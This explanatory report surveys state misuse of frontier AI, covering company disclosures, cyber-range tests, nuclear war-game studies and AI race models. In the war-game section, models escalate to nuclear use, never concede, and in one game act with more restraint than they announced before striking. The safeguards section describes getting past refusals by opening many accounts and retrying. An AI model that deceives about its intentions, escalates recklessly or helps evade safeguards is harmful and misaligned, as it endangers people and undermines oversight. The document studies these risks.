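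Iranian operatives have also used AI to study foreign targets. One used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and in Jewish organisations abroad. The Iran-linked user who tried to target American naval forces compiled a list of US personnel from the captions of public military photographs. A hacking group that Google thinks belongs to the Revolutionary Guards has used Gemini to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop its attack infrastructure, according to Ynet.

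### Weapons work

The cases closest to mass violence involve weapons, though Anthropic knows of none that produced a working system. Engineers in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a planned missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. They test-fired one guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. The Iranian-backed Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen, but Anthropic did not say who employed the engineers.

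A Chinese researcher, whom Anthropic linked to institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, built software for deciding which air defences to attack first. Partway through, the researcher changed the practice scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In Russia, a small team tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets without human approval. Anthropic judged the team members to be freelancers, although they claimed to have received state funding.

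Anthropic also found researchers connected with state institutions using Claude to work on dangerous viruses and toxins. It withheld the countries' names and did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, because the same research can lead to vaccines or medicines. In a 30-day check of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it counted roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat.

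The deadliest reported use of a frontier model by any state is the American military's use of Claude in its war with Iran. American officials do not regard it as misuse, though Iranian officials would presumably rank it first among hostile uses of AI.

### How far to trust the record

An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, and state hackers can avoid being seen by running open-weight models on computers that no AI company monitors. One Chinese spy group broke into American medical institutions and installed a model on its victims' own cloud computers, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The victims paid for the computing, and no AI provider could read the group's requests or ban its account.

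The published cases may also overrepresent careless users, because groups that reveal less about themselves are harder to catch and identify. The Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but told Claude which institutions they worked for. A Chinese user mentioned being an information security officer for the state.

Attacks are also becoming harder to attribute because AI lets almost anyone carry out broad, complex operations. Investigators used to treat the skill and scale of an operation as signs that a government was behind it. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used stolen access to Claude to get into at least 14 of 42 targets connected mainly with European politics. Anthropic says an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible.

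The companies also have a commercial interest in what they publish. WDBO noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its September report came out. Google announced a new AI security service alongside its November findings, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, and frightening stories about AI-driven attacks can help sell such products. But Anthropic also disclosed embarrassing details, including times its safeguards failed, that a company seeking only good publicity would probably have left out.

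Even an honest company cannot easily measure uplift, which is how much more a group can do with AI than without it. Anthropic can count the targets that a Russian group attacked with Claude, but not how many it would have attacked otherwise. The attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. There is therefore good evidence that AI increased the speed and scale of attacks, but only weak evidence that it gave any state a new ability.

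The Chinese embassy dismissed the December accusations as "politically motivated disinformation", but such denials don't establish much, because a government would deny spying whether or not it had done it. American officials have released little evidence that outsiders could check.

The largest gap in the public record concerns Western governments. Anthropic could not see what the American military asked Claude to do, so an American hacking operation run with Claude would not have appeared in its reports, and a victim in Beijing or Moscow might never learn that AI was involved. President Trump has openly acknowledged the spying itself, telling Fox News after the December reports, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and adding that he thought the Americans did it better.

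## What would catastrophic misuse by a state look like?

A state could cause a catastrophe by using AI to attack another country's power, water or banks, or to speed up a chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme. Its leaders could also turn a conflict into a much larger war by following a model's bad advice, or use a long lead in AI to coerce other countries and crush opposition at home. The state-linked groups that investigators have caught using AI were mostly spying, stealing or spreading propaganda, which falls far short of catastrophic misuse. The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because researchers can test AI's hacking ability directly. For the other dangers, they rely mostly on simulations, history and argument.

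### How states differ from terrorists

How much an actor gains from AI depends on what it could already do. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that AI may give small groups or even individuals abilities that once belonged to sophisticated militaries. A large state already has such a military, and it employs virologists, weapons engineers and professional hackers, who learn little from a model that explains their own field to them.

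But a state can do far more with a small improvement. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its biological attacks failed, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and could produce anthrax by the tonne. A good AI adviser might have corrected some of the sect's mistakes, but it could not have given the sect factories or missiles like the Soviet Union's.

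Uplift also varies between states. North Korea and Iran have fewer specialists than the United States or China, so AI may help them more.

Deterrence works better on states than on terrorist groups because states have more to lose. A government has cities, an army and leaders who want to stay in power, all of which an enemy can threaten. A terrorist group may have no territory, and some of its members may be willing to die. But a threat of retaliation only works if the victim can tell whom to punish. Chan worries that a group could disguise its attack as another country's work. A state could also pass its tools to a militia or a criminal gang and deny any part in the attack. Such a denial becomes more believable as AI lets amateurs carry out complex hacks.

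### Attacks on power, water and finance

Hackers could cause blackouts long before they had AI agents. In December 2015, a group that American officials tie to Russia cut off power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. A catastrophe would require a blackout over a much larger area that lasted for weeks, until hospitals and water pumps ran out of generator fuel. The attackers would have to break into many companies, learn how each one's equipment works, and strike them all before anyone could make repairs.

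That takes more skilled people than most states have, and AI could supply some of the labour. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of agents searching for flaws in parallel and writing code to get round defences as they meet them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI probably won't change what hostile actors want but is highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

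The strongest evidence of this ability comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

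In a cybersecurity simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is about $11 an hour, far less than a skilled hacker earns. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

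The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The simulated computers ran automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside. AISI plans to fix this and to test models starting both inside and outside the network.

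Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The comparison is rough because the simulated network is small and has no real users or cloud services.

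Zero Energy simulates a company's office network, but an attacker who wants to stop a power station or waterworks also has to take over the machinery's control systems. AISI simulates these in Cooling Tower. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Causing lasting damage to a real plant would be harder, because real plants have mechanical safety devices and staff who can run equipment by hand.

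The best-defended targets may still withstand AI-assisted attacks, but many water companies and small electricity suppliers have much weaker defences. The security firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra tasks that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

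These abilities will also spread. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months. Haigh cites this estimate and expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Governments without a frontier AI company could then use that ability too.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that an attack on the country's critical infrastructure with AI-powered ransomware was highly likely by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Ransomware locks computers until the victim pays, and criminals use it more than governments do. Such an attack could close a hospital for weeks and still fall well short of a national catastrophe. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British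 infrastructure and was best placed to do it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which itself hacks foreign networks, and Beijing has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

States have strong reasons not to carry out such an attack in peacetime. A government that blacked out much of a rival country for weeks would have to expect retaliation, possibly with missiles. An attack on the financial system would also hurt the attacker. China, for example, holds hundreds of billions of dollars in American government debt. Malicious software can spread beyond its target. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the American and British governments blame on Russia's military, targeted Ukraine but damaged companies around the world, including Russian ones.

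These restraints weaken once a war has started or looks unavoidable, because the attacker already expects retaliation. American officials fear that intruders now in the country's power and water systems are preparing for such a moment. China might, for example, attack utilities to delay an American response to an invasion of Taiwan, and AI would let it attack more of them at once.

### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

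A state that wants its first nuclear bomb mainly lacks enriched uranium or plutonium, and no AI model can replace the plants that make them. AI might help engineers run simulations, keep machinery working or find suppliers that sanctions have missed. This could shorten a programme like Iran's, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much. For the United States, Russia and China, a better warhead design would add little to arsenals that can already destroy any country.

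AI could make a larger difference in biology. Chan points to specialised design tools, distinct from chatbots, that help researchers plan and test new proteins and viruses. He fears that someone could use them to make a disease more contagious or more lethal, and that AI could help with dispersal, which is otherwise a major obstacle. Chan writes about terrorists, but the worry may apply even more to states. Design tools are more useful to scientists who can test the designs in a laboratory than to novices, who gain most from models that explain known methods. States could therefore benefit substantially even though they already have experts.

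There is little direct evidence of what catastrophic misuse by a state would look like. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology. But testing a model alone can't show how much time the model would save a government laboratory with its own specialists. Anthropic found state-linked research on dangerous viruses and toxins, but that research is not known to have produced a weapon.

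A secret programme that used open-weight models would not appear in a company's logs. Governments are also poor at spotting such programmes by other means. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, and Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Countries have never agreed on a way to check compliance with the treaty. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, replying to Chan, notes that laboratories and computers are harder to find than nuclear programmes, which have large, distinctive sites.

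Fear of harming itself restrains a state most when the weapon is a contagious disease, because an epidemic released abroad is likely to spread back to its own population. A government could try to vaccinate its people first, but a campaign of that size would be hard to hide.

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so a government that uses them puts its own side at less risk than it would with a contagious pathogen. Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988, and Western governments concluded that the Syrian army had killed at least hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in 2013. In both cases the victims had no comparable way to strike back. Deterrence protects countries that can retaliate, or have allies who will, much better than it protects a minority from its own government.

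### Escalation on a model's advice

A war that grows because leaders trusted a model's bad advice only partly fits the definition of catastrophic misuse, because the leaders would use force deliberately but would not intend the catastrophe. Large states already have plenty of experienced strategists, but a model would give them more options, faster, when they have little time to think. In the Iran war, American commanders were already working from targets that software had suggested.

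*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) distinguishes between a model that advises officials and one with authority to act. An advisory model seems safer because a human still decides, but officials who face too much information may come to approve its proposals with little thought, leaving the model making the decisions in practice.

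To see how models behave with authority, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral situation. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even from the neutral start. The copies tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results, and the models are now far out of date.

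*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in more detailed crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, they announced an intention and then chose one of about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

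The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for military targets on the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice.

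The models almost never backed down. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one in any game, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 was much more willing to use nuclear weapons in war games that had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75% of its matches. In one game with a deadline, it often acted with more restraint than it had announced, then on the nineteenth turn launched a large nuclear attack that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A defence ministry that tested such a model only in scenarios without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

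The sample is small. Each model played 14 sides, counting the games against itself, so a single game moves a figure in the table by about seven percentage points. The instructions also encouraged conflict. Payne's briefing described one leader as unpredictable, and a scenario about a rising power included a warning that the power's opportunity might not come again. Every game produced a winner. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

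A simulated leader also loses only a game, whereas a president who starts a nuclear war may lose cities, family and their own life. Real leaders do make concessions, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba and the United States quietly agreed to remove its own from Turkey. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Rivera and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by telling their models that the consequences were real, but nobody can be sure what difference that made.

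The objection is a good reason not to read Payne's percentages as forecasts of war. It is less reassuring about using models as advisers, because an adviser that does not share the leader's fear may recommend steps the leader would never have thought of alone. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models chose more aggressive actions than human national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and easily changed their choices when the scenario was framed differently. A leader can reject such advice, but that is harder when there are only minutes to decide and every option on the screen is an attack.

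Governments have so far kept nuclear launch decisions in human hands, and the fear of mutual destruction gives them good reason to. But according to research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that Payne describes, a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because the leader has less power to back out. A government worried about looking weak might therefore hand some control to such a system.

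### Coercion and mass repression

A state far ahead in AI could threaten to shut down a weaker country's networks or to track and destroy its forces. Countries without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would be most exposed, although even Iran has held out against the United States.

Rivals could act before the lead grew too large. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack if both would be destroyed. Each state would know that the others could sabotage its data centres, so none would dare to bid for dominance. Hatz also reviews a proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues that relies on threats to retaliate against anyone who attacks important AI infrastructure. This conflicts with the first proposal, which depends on states being willing to attack data centres.

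To deter one another by threatening sabotage, states must also be able to see one another's progress in AI. Inspectors and satellites can find a uranium plant, but the decisive advance in AI might be a software improvement inside a building that looks the same as before. A state could miss it, or strike because of a false alarm and start the war the threat was supposed to prevent.

A government can use AI against its own people without leading other countries in AI. Dictatorships have always needed many staff to watch the population. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers for some 16 million people, and much of what they collected was never used. A model can read every message and connect it with a person's travel, purchases and friends. Chinese and Iranian security bodies have already used Claude for some of this work.

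Repressive governments also need people who will carry out orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, soldiers did not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed. With drones and software that choose their targets, a government would not depend on soldiers' willingness to attack. No government is known to have an automated force able to replace soldiers on that scale, but one that did could survive protests that would have brought down earlier regimes.

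The closest real example of software used in mass repression is in China's Xinjiang region. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that police there used a data platform to flag people for investigation and sent some of them to detention camps. Researchers have estimated that the camps held a million or more people, mostly Uyghurs. The Chinese government called them vocational training centres. The platform relied on much simpler technology than today's models, and the camps required many guards. This suggests that AI makes such a campaign cheaper to run, but that the government decides whether to carry one out.

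Outside pressure restrains a state's use of AI against its own citizens less than it restrains the other dangers in this section. Countries rarely go to war to protect people from their own government, and sanctions over Xinjiang did not threaten Beijing's hold on power. The main restraints are domestic, including courts, elections, a free press and officials who refuse to take part. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance therefore matters even though the United States is a democracy.

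### What company safety frameworks cover

AI companies set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks and must add protections when a model reaches one. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when the user gives it only a goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

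The definition concerns what the model can do alone, so it applies equally whether the user is an amateur or an intelligence agency. It is less informative about professional hackers working with a model below the threshold, which is the more likely situation for a state. AISI's December test has the same gap because it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set one threshold for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The thresholds differ because a model useful to an amateur may add little to a government laboratory. Anthropic still has to estimate how much a model would help a state programme without seeing what such a programme can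 already do.

Reaching a threshold triggers safeguards, which mostly affect people who use the model through the company. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. A patient state could open many accounts and keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. In practice, attempts resemble one another and monitoring may catch the user first, so the real chance could be much lower.

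A state can avoid the safeguards altogether by running an open-weight model or stealing a closed one. A government that is an AI company's customer may not need to do either, since it can ask the company for a model that rarely refuses, as the Pentagon did.

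## Does racing for AI make a catastrophe more likely?

Racing could lead to catastrophe in two ways. Developers in a hurry may build powerful AI that they cannot control, and a state that fears losing may attack the leader before it wins. Most researchers who have modelled AI races expect competition to make loss of control more likely. They disagree about whether a close race is worse than a lopsided one, and about whether rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress. The disaster in these models is usually an accident that harms everyone, so it could come from a friendly government's laboratory as easily as from a hostile one's.

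### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) sets out the simplest model. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

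The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster. The chance that it works equals the winner's safety, so a winner with a safety of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this chance.

How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's "enmity" is how much it minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

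Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 1, so the follower gains nothing if the leader wins. The leader would like to choose a safety of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. But the follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and it would do so because an almost 20% chance of success is better than nothing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the follower could win only by abandoning all precautions, which would make a disaster certain. The leader still wins, but the threat of being overtaken has raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 70%.

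In this model, disaster becomes more likely as the gap in ability narrows or enmity grows. The leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap shrinks to 0.05 and enmity stays at 1, the risk of disaster rises to 95%. If the gap stays at 0.3 and enmity halves, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader takes full precautions and the risk disappears.

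These percentages show which way the risk moves when the conditions of the race change. For example, the race becomes safer when skill matters much more than haste, because cutting corners then gains a team little. The paper therefore suggests steering research towards kinds of AI in which recklessness brings little advantage. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a laboratory's ability or precautions on such a scale. The model also assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, which is much too pessimistic for the AI of 2026.

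### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues' third, less intuitive result comes from comparing races in which teams don't know anyone's ability, even their own, with races in which they know more about abilities. The table applies the paper's formulas to races in which each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
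|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% risk of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting a corner would decide the race, but it knows that doing so would make its own AI more dangerous. Once it learns that a rival is close, it knows how much it would gain by cutting the corner. The bottom row also shows that adding competitors raises the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have won, but the least cautious serious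 competitor in a race may push the others to move as fast as it does.

The result about information depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck. In their model, a better score only makes a state more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A state that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 10.

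When two states in this model learn each other's abilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is very decisive, so public knowledge of abilities is usually safer than private knowledge. During the development of the first atomic bomb, the American government worried about a German bomb project that was actually far behind. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

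It is hard to tell which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one, because researchers then know what to do. Frontier models have mostly improved this way, through more compute and better training. But an unexpected new method could give a weaker competitor a chance, and Chinese laboratories have often done more with their chips than American officials expected.

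### How safety research can raise the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a state wait until it understands the technology better, which neither of the models above allows. Two states gradually learn how the technology works, and at each step either can use it or hold off. A state that uses it can also choose between a more powerful version and a safer one.

In this model, making a technology safer can increase the total danger. Suppose a state would refuse to use a new weapon with a 40% chance of causing a shared disaster, but would accept a 20% chance. Research that cuts the weapon's risk from 40% to 20% then raises the actual risk from zero to 20%, because the state starts using it. Further research that cuts the weapon's risk to 5% lowers the actual risk. Economists call this behaviour risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has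 better brakes.

Stafford and colleagues found that safety research is more likely to reduce overall danger when enmity is high. Bitter enemies would use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer can only help. Between milder rivals, a small safety improvement may tempt someone who would otherwise have waited. Anthropic's filters had a slightly similar effect, because the company would probably not have sold Fable 5 to the public without them.

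Stafford and colleagues also qualify the lesson that close races are the most dangerous. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up, so a gap is safer. But a very hostile and fairly capable follower will use the technology early to try to catch up, and the risk falls once it has drawn level. They compare this to a running race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and runners who are hopelessly behind give up, but a runner who is a little behind may take a short cut. American policy has tried to keep China behind but has not been able to make it give up, which could leave China in the position of the runner who is a little behind.

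### What people do in simulated races

Models of AI races assume that competitors calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired up participants, who chose in each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Every Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of suffering a setback after winning or drawing the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players couldn't plan around a known final round.

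The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely than bold ones. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 80% higher after an opponent had done so. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

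These later findings need a new experiment to confirm them, since the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. Also, a reckless player's setback in the game hurt only that player, whereas people worry most that recklessness with AI could ruin everyone. That risk might make people more careful, or less careful because they would no longer bear all the harm themselves.

Intelligence Rising is a richer simulation in which players usually form four teams, representing governments such as those of the US and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The players decide what to research, what to release and how to treat one another. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators'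 experience of running 43 games over four years. It concludes that races destabilised the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these tended not to be robust.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that teams losing the race in the games regularly started a military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect a state that is behind to feel justified in attacking the leader, because it has no promise that the winner will respect its independence.

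The evidence from these games consists of facilitators' impressions, not counts of outcomes under controlled conditions. The designers also set the rules, including how quickly AI becomes powerful, and players who start a war lose nothing in real life. The games are therefore better evidence of how a conflict could begin than of how likely one is.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Some people, including Amodei, accept that racing is dangerous and conclude that the careful side should get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. The simplest race model supports this conclusion, because in that model a competitor that is far enough ahead takes full precautions.

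But the leader has to keep its lead. Toby Ord expects AI secrets to leak, as those of the American atomic bomb project did, and he rejects plans to put off safety work until just before very powerful AI arrives. As Hatz explains, the leader would have hardly any time left for that work if rivals were close behind.

A country's lead can also overstate how much time its companies have to spare. In the model, a company's spare time depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, foreign or domestic. An American company that is six months ahead of every Chinese one but three weeks ahead of another American company has only three weeks to spare. The US government could make the full six months usable by requiring all American developers to slow down together, but the Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. Still, Anthropic's decision to delay its next model for the sake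 of security shows that a company can use some of its lead for protection without being legally required to.

The risk also depends on how a country gets its lead. Suppose an American laboratory would build dangerously powerful AI in 24 months and a Chinese one in 30. If the Americans hurry and the Chinese keep pace by copying them, those times might fall to 16 and 22 months. The lead is still six months, but everyone has eight fewer months to learn how to control such a system. Slowing the rival down, for example with chip controls, widens the lead without shortening that time, but it may also create the hostile and fairly capable follower that Stafford and colleagues consider most dangerous.

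### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before China could. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons against it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions.

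The race could start a war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories while they still could, probably with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to avoid nuclear retaliation. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would not reassure them, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

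A government racing to build superintelligence could avoid an attack by its rivals if they did not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would have no reason to race. Keeping the project secret might also work, except that satellites can see data centres, and spies can track the chips, electricity and researchers. The last possibility is that the rivals think they can win and so have no need to attack, but then the race must be close, and the leader has no spare time for safety. So a lead big enough to leave time for safety would also give rivals a reason to attack.

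The second conclusion is that the winner might lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous thing to lose control of. To give anyone a decisive advantage, it would have to improve so quickly that rivals could not catch up or interfere, which would leave its makers little time to test whether their safeguards still worked. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control would be, arguing only that it is more likely if AI can provide such an advantage, as racers assume.

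The third risk is to the winner's own citizens. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could overpower foreign armies could overpower domestic opponents too. A democracy that raced in secret to save itself from dictatorship might end up with a few officials or executives whom no court or parliament could restrain.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who accept all this still think racing is inevitable. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this as a central belief of those who favour racing and argue that it is wrong, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

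Katzke and Futerman propose a different game, called a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it expects the other to. The left side of the table shows their payoffs. The right side changes only the prize for racing alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

| What the two states do | Payoffs in the trust dilemma | Payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma |
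|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

With the left-hand payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will hold back too. If the lone racer's prize rose from 2 to 9, that threshold would rise to 50%. If the prize were above 10, the state should race whatever it expects its rival to do. The numbers are illustrative, but the choice depends on what a leader expects from racing alone. The right-hand payoffs fit a leader who thinks the likely result is a controlled, victorious superintelligence, while the left-hand payoffs fit one who mostly expects a war, an uncontrollable machine or a coup.

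A trust dilemma is easier to escape, but escaping it still takes trust. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing companies, reaches a similar result. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies can't easily see whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going and hopes the others will give up first.

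Katzke and Futerman think states could check compliance with an agreement because a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI. This is the least convincing part of their case. Companies build ever more powerful general-purpose models to sell to the public, and several already say they aim to build superintelligence. An inspector at one of their data centres might find the same chips doing the same kind of work whether the company was training a better office assistant or something much more dangerous.

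### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

States that cannot trust each other might instead deter each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want America to compete hard in AI but reject a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. They argue that China would not wait passively for an American project to succeed, because China would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of their AI or lost it.

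A worried state could respond in stages, first spying on its rival, then secretly sabotaging the rival's training runs or tampering with its model weights. It could then openly hack the power or cooling systems of data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that missiles would probably be unnecessary. They think a project could hardly protect itself, since burying its data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

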